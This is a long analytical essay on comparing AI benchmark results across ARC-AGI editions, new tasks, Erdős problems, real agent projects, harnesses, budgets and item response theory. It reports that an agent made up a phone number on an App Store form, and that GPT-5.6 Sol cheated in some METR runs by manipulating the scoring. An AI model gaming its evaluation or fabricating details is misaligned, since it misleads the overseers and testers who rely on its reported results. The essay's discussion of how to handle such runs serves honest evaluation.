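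When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These low scores could have several causes. The earlier gains on ARC-AGI-2 may have come mostly from practice with its format, but ARC-AGI-3 also required exploration, which ARC-AGI-2 did not test, and counted how many moves a system used.

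In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported higher scores on the semi-private games: 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done well at other games, including Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This suggests a skill that extends beyond ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI chose the examples and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a game the model may have known well. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is AGI.

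### What a new edition does to the record

Replacing a test makes practice on the old one less useful, but it also means that old and new scores can't be compared directly. A plot of the best ARC-AGI result over time, always using the newest edition, would rise to 88%, fall to 3%, climb past 50% and then drop below 1%, even though no system got worse.

The simplest repair is to give the same systems both editions. Chollet and colleagues did this in May 2025, using the semi-private sets:

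| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| 2024 contest winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |

ARC-AGI-2 was clearly much harder than ARC-AGI-1 for all of these systems, but their scores on it are too low to show how the two scales correspond. o3 was 18.5 points ahead of o3-mini on ARC-AGI-1, but they tied on ARC-AGI-2. The designers generally disregard ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5%. A useful comparison needs systems that score in the middle of the range on both editions, and few do when scores on a new edition start near zero.

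Scores on new editions start near zero because designers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. A low first score therefore partly reflects that choice, and is a poor measure of how far machines are from human ability in general. Designers who search every year for tasks that machines still do badly will probably keep finding them for a long time, even as these tasks become rarer. Chollet's own criterion for AGI is that it becomes impossible to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The evidence for this would be a failure to produce a new edition, rather than a score on an old one.

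The old edition can also stay in use for a while, so that new systems take both. ARC Prize is doing this with its contests, but 2026 is the last year for ARC-AGI-2. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop, reports that at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 the foundation planned yearly releases up to a fifth edition. The foundation gave no date for a fourth edition in its September report on Astra, but wrote that it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Such a test would probably have even less in common with the grid puzzles of 2019.

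## Setting tasks that nobody has seen before

Developers could practise for ARC-AGI without seeing its hidden tasks because they knew what such tasks look like. To prevent that, testers need tasks whose form and content are both hard to predict. They can generate new tasks by computer, or use questions other people have just written, new games, unsolved problems, or real projects. Real projects are much harder to prepare for than generated questions, but scores on them are much harder to compare.

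### Generated and freshly written questions

The easiest way to produce new questions is to fill in a template, such as "A shop sells pens at *a* pence each. Mia buys *b* of them and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get?" With 20 prices and 20 quantities, this template yields 400 questions, and the program that fills in the numbers can also work out the answers. Developers know that every question takes one multiplication and one subtraction, even though they can't know which numbers will come up. A model that has learned those two steps will get nearly all the questions right, so a tester learns little more from 400 questions than from five. The random programs that Legg and Veness used as environments were far more varied, but had little to do with human work. Like those programs, template questions should at least stay about equally hard from year to year.

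Two benchmarks launched in 2024 take their questions from new material that people regularly produce for other purposes. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and runs a model's programs against test cases. It records when each problem appeared, so a tester can count only those published after the model's training data ended. LiveBench draws on recent mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers, and replaces questions from time to time. All its questions have definite answers, so a computer can mark them without using another model as a judge.

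Testing models only on contest problems published after their training data ended protects against memorised answers, provided developers report that date correctly, but it leaves few questions to use. If one model's data ended in January and another's in June, only problems published since June are new to both, so a tester in September has three months' worth. Next month's contest will also call for much the same techniques as last month's. And contest organisers have little reason to keep the difficulty constant, because they only need to rank the people who enter each contest.

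### New games

The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, sends each program the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play starts. The programs play one another, so the results measure only how good each one is relative to its opponents. GVGAI, a later competition, uses simple arcade games and does not reveal the rules. It ranks programs by the games they win and the points they score. Entrants in both competitions know the language the organisers write the games in, which limits how strange a new game can be.

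Commercial games are more varied. On a podcast, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham mentioned the idea of testing how well an AI system can play the latest popular game on Steam, an online games shop. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubted that the result would show much about how the system would do as an office temp. Games are also difficult to use in practice because they are under copyright, run on different machines and often move too fast for a model that takes several seconds to reply.

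Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) get round these obstacles in *AI GAMESTORE* by making simplified copies of games. They ultimately want to sample from all the games that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. Legg and Hutter instead give most weight to environments that nobody would want to play in.

The researchers started with about 7,500 games, mostly from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, and kept only those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. An AI model then picked games that could work in a short, simple format. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote 100 of them as small browser games with keyboard controls. One researcher played each game and asked the model for corrections, usually over about five rounds. Each game took about half an hour to make, so the team can keep adding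 new ones. They published ten games and kept the other 90 private.

For comparison, 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 played all 100 games. The software paused the game every second while the model chose its next moves, and the models took more than ten times as long as people. A score of 100 on a game means the model matched the median person. The best model averaged 8.5, and the differences among the top six could easily have been due to chance. The models scored below 1 on 30% to 40% of the games and between 10 and 30 on most of the others. They did worst on games that depend on memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

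The average depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. They raised every score below 1 to 1 and then took the geometric mean. Suppose a model scores 30 on each of 65 games and 0 on the other 35. Its average would be about 9 by this method, about 4 if the minimum were 0.1, and about 20 as an ordinary mean. Each game's human median comes from only about 11 people. The results may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra did much better at ARC-AGI-3's games than the models of early 2026.

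Comparing models with people gives new games a rough common scale, which most unseen tasks lack. But developers still know in advance that the games will be short, casual and popular, and the software describes each one to the model. As with ARC-AGI-3, a company could also build its own practice games, in this case by copying the published method.

### Problems that nobody has solved

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data, but testers also have no known answer to grade against. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* therefore uses problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as a network with certain properties. This rules out most research mathematics, which requires proofs of general statements. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10% to 40% of those problems have no solution of the required kind, so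 even a perfect system might score only 60%.

Their own benchmark, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, accepts proofs. It uses problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who left many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 statements from 65 problems that were still open in August. He looked for problems interesting and difficult enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. The AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

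Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
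|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

Repeated attempts suggest that Astra's narrow lead, two problems solved to none, is real. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while the other four models made eight attempts at them in total and failed every time. If each of those eight attempts had an even chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would be about 1 in 256.

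The 3% figure depends much more on the budget than on luck. During the official run, Epoch AI did not yet know Astra's prices and assumed they were the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, which are about half as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to at least $545. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run for $405, and Epoch AI later removed that success from the score. With a limit of $405, the same run would have scored three out of 68.

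A system may fail this benchmark even when its mathematics is right, because it also has to write its proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. Lean lacks many standard results that a journal proof could cite, so a Lean proof has to include a proof of each missing result it uses.

Developers also know which areas of mathematics to prepare for. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight might conceivably settle all seven.

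By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The share solved had risen to a quarter in under two months, but this is not a benchmark score because the outside solutions did not come from runs under the benchmark's rules. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, explain that such announcements are hard to interpret because companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much mathematicians helped.

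### Real projects

Other testers give real work to an AI agent, a model that can use a computer to carry out a long task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call such tests open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agent works on one or a few tasks, often on live websites or with real customers. People may help it past obstacles that are not part of the test, such as a check that the user is human. The researchers judge the result mainly by reading the record of what the agent did. Earlier examples include an agent that ran an office shop and a team of agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, for about $20,000.

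In their own first test, they asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the submission than the programming, because submitting the app meant handling certificates, writing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of this went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

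People stepped in five times. The researchers blamed the agent for only one of these, when it couldn't find login details that it already had. The record also shows that the agent made up a phone number on Apple's form, a problem that a pass mark would have hidden. The app has a sound switch that does nothing.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research projects using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

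The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same faults.

An AI developer can hardly train a model for a specific unpublished research question, although it can train one on research in general. It can prepare more easily for a project on the open internet. Anyone can read Apple's instructions for developers, and later models may also have access to accounts of the earlier test, so the same project would be easier a year later.

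### Why a lower score may not mean a weaker system

Suppose a system passes 12 of 20 unseen tasks in spring, and its successor passes 9 of 20 new ones in autumn. The pass rate has fallen from 60% to 45%, but the successor may still be better.

| Possible reason for the fall | Data that would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Chance | More tasks, and several attempts at each |
| Harder tasks in autumn | The spring system's results on the autumn tasks |
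| A weaker system | Both systems' results on the same new tasks |
| Earlier practice that suited the spring tasks | Both systems' results on new tasks from another source |
| Stricter grading | New marks for all the work from the same graders, who don't know which system did it |
| Less human help | A record of every intervention |
| Less money or time | The cost of each attempt, and a second run with equal budgets |

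Chance alone could easily produce this result. The difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than the fall. The tester would need nearly 90 tasks each time for a 15-point fall to equal two standard errors.

The most useful check is to give the spring system the autumn tasks. If it passes only three of them, the autumn tasks were probably harder and the successor is probably better. If the spring and autumn tests had no system or task in common, even many more trials could not separate ability from difficulty.

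People are not very good at judging in advance how hard a task will be for AI. Adamczewski told the podcast that he had expected MirrorCode, his benchmark of large programming tasks, to be very hard, but models could do many of its early tasks before it was released. Two sets of problems from the same source can also differ in difficulty. An earlier AI system tried 353 statements based on Erdős problems and settled nine, or 2.5%, which is close to Astra's 2.9%. But those statements were the ones that volunteers had translated into Lean, whereas Bloom picked his for their difficulty. The similar percentages are therefore almost no evidence of which system is better at mathematics.

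Human graders also add variation to the scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The authors who graded the agents' papers knew their subject far better than most reviewers do, but they also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The scores were low enough that such preferences probably didn't decide the outcome, though they could easily do so for a better paper.

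The help an agent receives and the money spent on it can be just as hard to compare. In the App Store test, the researchers had to restart the agent's software after a crash and chose not to count this against the agent, which they describe as a judgment call. In the projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, spending ranged from less than $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. If the successor in the example had a tenth of the spring budget, its nine passes might be the more impressive result.

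### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Some designers make sure a new test is hard by trying the questions on current models and keeping those the models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a large set of expert-level questions, used this method. Contributors had to test their questions on a group of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

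When designers remove the questions that a current model can answer, the first scores are low by design, as they are with each new edition of ARC-AGI. Filtering also biases the test against the model used as the filter. Suppose models A and B can each answer 300 of 1,000 candidate questions, with only 150 in common. If the designers remove every question that A gets right, 700 remain. A scores zero on them, while B gets 150 right and scores 21%. The two models are equally able, but if B comes out six months later, a chart of the scores will show a sudden advance.

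In practice, A would score a little above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The gap would also be smaller if the models tended to get the same questions right, or if the designers used several models as filters. But models that played no part in the filtering would still have an advantage.

Benchmarks of unsolved problems have a similar bias. Bloom chose only problems that were still open in August 2026, which left out any that AI had already solved. He estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then, and these don't count toward the scores of the models that solved them.

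The bias will grow as more solutions appear. To guard against memorised answers, Epoch AI plans to drop the solved problems once newer models may have read the published solutions, and to compare all models on the rest. But dropping the 17 problems with known solutions would reduce Astra's score from 3% to zero, because it has solved none of the other 51. If a later model solved two of those 51, its score would be compared with zero, even though Astra had solved some of the original problems.

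Designers can avoid the trap by choosing tasks before they see any model's answers. If they need a filter, they can leave the filtering models out of the comparison and report how many candidate questions those models answered correctly. Without a filter, the test may be too easy. Burnham thinks a benchmark is useful even if models score 100% on it at release, because it shows they can already do that kind of task.

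### What one success can prove

Tasks of unknown difficulty can still show whether a system can do something at all. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's first important results on open problems as an "existence proof". Erdős's problem 1 dates from 1931, and Astra's disproof shows that an AI system can settle a mathematical question that had been open for decades. That conclusion holds whether or not problem 1 is harder than problem 126.

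The argument requires a correct result that the system produced itself and could not have looked up. FrontierMath Erdős meets these conditions unusually well. A computer checks the proof, no solution was known when the test began, and nobody helps the system during an attempt. The App Store test is less clear-cut. It shows that an agent can get an app through Apple's review with very little help, but the app's useless sound switch is a reason not to conclude that the agent can make a good one. That narrower conclusion was enough for the researchers' purpose. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because anyone who wanted to flood the store with poor apps could use the same method.

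A single success is weak evidence of how often a system will succeed. At the official run's rate, each solution to an Erdős problem cost about $10,000, including the failed attempts. Failures are even weaker evidence. A model that solves none of 68 such problems could still have a success rate of about 4% on problems of that kind, and it might do better with a larger budget or without having to use Lean. But a regulator worried about a dangerous capability may have to act on the first verified success, before there is a reliable estimate of the success rate.

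## Keeping the test conditions the same

A model's success rate depends on the test conditions. Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores if one allows the model more money or more attempts, or marks the answers more strictly. The harness can matter as much as any of these, because it is the software that supplies the prompts and tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

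Suppose two models score 62% and 58% on the same test. If both ran in the same harness, the scores are evidence that the first model is better in that harness. If each company built its own harness, the scores compare two complete systems, and the first model may have scored higher because of its harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare this to motor racing, where a test bench compares engines but a lap time also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both kinds of comparison are useful, but they should be ranked separately. Zhu and colleagues want testers to state which kind they are making, which parts of the set-up they held fixed, whether they tried more than one set of conditions, and which other results are comparable.

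Most of the conditions in this table come from their paper:

| Condition to fix or report | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model settings | More reasoning effort may help, and the same model can give different answers on different serving software |
| Access to the model | A provider's safety filter may block a request, which the test then records as a wrong answer |
| Prompts | Worked examples, or instructions to plan and try again, can help |
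| Memory | A harness may keep, summarise or delete earlier work |
| Tools | One harness repairs a badly formed command, while another counts it as an error |
| Environment | Search results on the live web change from day to day |
| Budget | A limit on money, time or moves ends some attempts early |
| Attempts | The tester may report the first result, the best or the average |
| Grading | Graders may reward speed or partial success, or only a complete answer |

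Fixing every condition in the table still wouldn't make a comparison neutral, because a shared harness may lack a feature that one of the models was trained to use. OpenAI made this complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### What the model can remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games in the company's own harness. Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games in the official harness, so the change of harness roughly tripled the score. Comparing 38.3% with Sol's earlier leaderboard score of 7.8%, from July 2026, would overstate the gain as about fivefold, because the leaderboard uses the semi-private games.

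The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but this has the same flaw because the Opus figure is a leaderboard score. The difference between the two sets of games is hard to correct for. ARC Prize's launch paper described the hidden games as harder than the public ones, but its testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

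The two harnesses differ in what they keep from the model's earlier moves. In these games the model makes one move at a time, and before each move the harness sends it the history so far as text. The official harness kept a record of past moves with brief notes, but it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including whatever Sol had found out at the start.

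OpenAI turned on two settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps earlier private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. With both on, Sol produced about a sixth as much text. In one game, where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

The scoring rule makes forgetting especially costly. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level is

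(human moves ÷ model moves)²

with a maximum of 100%, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many moves as that player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. If Sol had completed the same levels in both harnesses, it would have needed only about 41% fewer moves to go from 13.3% to 38.3%. The rule also makes the percentages look lower than a reader might expect. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

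### General settings and custom-built harnesses

OpenAI argues that testers should use the two settings because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them, and because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A test without them measures the model in a state that few users encounter. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the set-up was the same for every provider. ARC Prize may have reached OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

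Chollet moved partway towards OpenAI's position. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. He conceded that testing each company's models with different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

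An experiment with Duke University shows why he objects to custom-built harnesses. On a game that was already known, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-written harness and 0% without it. On an unfamiliar game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. Two games are limited evidence, and the second may have been harder. But we would expect this pattern when people work out part of the solution themselves and build it into the harness, because their work doesn't help with a game they didn't have in mind.

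Retained reasoning is clearly on the permitted side of Chollet's line because it contains nothing about games. Other cases will be harder to judge. For example, a company could adjust a general memory feature until its ARC-AGI-3 score improved, then offer the feature to all its customers. The best check would be to test whether the feature also helps on long tasks that the company did not use to tune it.

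ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses and labels them separately. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort:

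| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. For this model and these games, better memory helped more than any amount of extra reasoning before each move.

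Constantin also points out that many reports, including her own publication's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. That is still a gain of about 55 points in less than two months, but the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

ARC Prize's policy is right that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a company deciding whether to use Astra, because its staff would have those memory features too. A forecaster needs a series of scores from one harness, and the Standard harness is the safer choice because no company can redesign it. It is harder to say which score is better for comparing a machine with a person. People who play these games remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so if a harness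 deletes a model's reasoning, the model and the person play under different conditions.

### Budgets and single runs

A spending limit can change a result as much as a harness can. The ARC Prize policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that. The foundation may have made an exception or be counting runs differently. In the Standard harness, lower reasoning effort made a run more expensive because Astra needed many more moves, even though it reasoned less before each one. A $30,000 limit would not have affected the run at maximum effort but would have stopped the other three early, which would probably have widened the gaps between their scores.

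The foundation runs each test only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores could be luck, and the 99.9% that made the headlines is the best of several results. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. The first figure matches the run at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to a better run. The announcement's comparison scores in mathematics also changed. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and rose to 83% the next day. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal. Anyone who copies a score from such a table should record when they copied it.

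An agent's score can vary a good deal between runs even if nothing in the set-up has changed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested AI agents that look for the cause of a fault in a computer system. With a model called Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical runs. A rival agent scored between 66% and 71%, so a tester who ran each agent once could have concluded that either one was better.

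### Solving a task once and solving it every time

The average of many runs gives a steadier score, but it hides how the failures are spread. Imagine two systems that both average 50%. System A solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest. System B has an even chance on every task, whatever happened on earlier attempts. If each makes four attempts at every task, the scores are:

| System | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all four times |
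|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Researchers write the measure in the third column as pass@4 and the one in the last column as pass^4. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. More attempts therefore raise the first measure and lower the second. Nobody can convert one measure into the other from an average score alone, since A and B have the same average.

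The right measure depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so a mathematician loses only money if three out of four attempts fail. But a firm that lets a system pay its invoices unsupervised needs every payment to be right.

The fault-finding agents show how much a score from one run can miss. Replacing Luna with a stronger model, Sol, raised the share of faults that an agent found at least once in three runs by only 2 to 7 points. But the share that it found in some runs and missed in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share found in every run rose by at least 26 points. Counting only whether an agent ever found a fault would have shown little difference between the two models.

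Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this kind of consistency and released it in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 simple questions in groups of four, with each group made up of close variants of one task. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Each question needs a single reply and no tools, which removes most of the harness's influence.

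The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and solved every group at least once. On the strict measure, which requires consistent success across a group, these five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

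The stricter count alone explains most of the top models' drop. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Its users would still notice the difference, because roughly one in nine groups of four answers would contain a mistake.

These figures don't show how reliable models are on everyday questions in general. The researchers started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so they left out questions that all five consistently answered correctly. The five models were current in May and June 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from the advantage that newer models have on any test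 built from older models' mistakes. Google DeepMind has kept 432 of the questions private to slow down deliberate preparation, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

### When the system acts on the scoring

All these ways of counting assume that a pass means the system did the task. But a capable system may manipulate the scoring process to get a pass without doing the task. The tester then has to decide how to count that run.

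METR faced this decision when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR considers none of the three robust.

No way of counting runs that involve cheating is clearly right. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, of which 50 succeed and 30 fail without cheating, and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 62.5% if the tester leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out assumes that it would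 have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it.

A time horizon magnifies such differences, because success rates usually fall only gradually as tasks get longer. If the rate dropped by 10 points each time task length doubled, the 20 points between the strictest and most lenient rules would change the horizon by a factor of four. Testers can at least show readers how much the choice of rule matters by publishing the result under every rule, as METR did with its three figures. Closing the loophole and running the tasks again would be better, but testers would also have to rerun the earlier models, which were tested under different conditions.

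## Putting different tests on one scale

Two scores from the same harness, budget and graders can still be impossible to compare because one test was harder than the other. Examination boards faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because pupils who sit different papers compete for the same places. The boards use item response theory, which estimates the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Researchers now use it to compare AI systems that never took the same test. The method depends on what the tests have in common, usually a few systems that took both, and developers can tune those systems to a test as easily as any others.

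### Ability, difficulty and slope

Ability minus difficulty can be any number, but a score has to stay between 0% and 100%. Item response theory converts one into the other with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, systems one, two and three units above the difficulty should score 73%, 88% and 95%, respectively.

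A tester converts a score back to an ability using the odds, which are the right answers divided by the wrong ones. A score of 60% gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. With a slope of 1, the system's ability is 0.41 units above the test's difficulty.

A test's slope is how sharply it separates systems whose ability is close to the test's difficulty. Textbooks call this discrimination, according to a comment on the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's own scale.

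| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A system has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better for distinguishing systems of similar ability, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

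### Linking two tests through an anchor

Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the expected score. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, so the zero point is a free choice. This is harmless while all the tests are connected through shared systems or items. But if two tests have no system and no item in common, we can add 5 to the abilities and difficulties for test 2 alone and still predict every score equally well. The systems that took test 2 could therefore be better or worse than the others by any amount. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, and adding more separate items to each test would not help.

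An anchor, a system that took both tests, removes this freedom. In the following example both tests have a slope of 1.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | not taken |
| B | not taken | 60% |
| X (anchor) | 50% | 30% |

X scored 50% on test 1, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It scored 30% on test 2, which gives odds of 3/7. The logarithm of those odds is −0.85, so test 2 is 0.85 units harder than test 1. A and B are each 0.41 units above the difficulty of the test they took. B is therefore 0.85 units better than A, although they have the same score. B is 1.25 units above the difficulty of test 1, so it would probably score about 78% there.

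Chance affects all four scores. If each test has 100 items, the gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.41 units, so a gap of 0.85 is only just distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 items per test, the standard error is 0.13.

The assumption about slopes matters even more. If test 2 had a slope of 0.5, the same scores would put B 2.1 units above A, and its expected score on test 1 would be 92%. The tester can't tell from one anchor which slope is right. At least two are needed, preferably far apart in ability, and both should score well away from 0% and 100%.

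The five systems tested on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 scored too low on ARC-AGI-2 to meet that last condition. If both editions had a slope of 1, ARC-AGI-2 would be 2.5 units harder than ARC-AGI-1 based on the 2020 contest winner's scores, and 3.9 units harder based on the 2024 winner's. The predicted ARC-AGI-1 score for a later system that scored 50% on ARC-AGI-2 would then be anywhere from 93% to 98%.

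### When the anchor has practised

Suppose that X's developer had trained it on test 1, and that X would have scored 40% rather than 50% without that training. Test 1's difficulty is then 0.41 units above X's ability, and test 2 is only 0.44 units harder than test 1. The gap between A and B falls from 0.85 to 0.44 units, and B's expected score on test 1 falls from 78% to 70%. The ten extra points in X's score had nearly doubled the apparent gap between A and B, even though their own scores were not inflated.

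Testers use anchors because they don't know how hard a new test is. If an anchor has been gamed, preparation affects the calculation again, and this is harder to notice because readers who check A's and B's scores will find nothing wrong with them.

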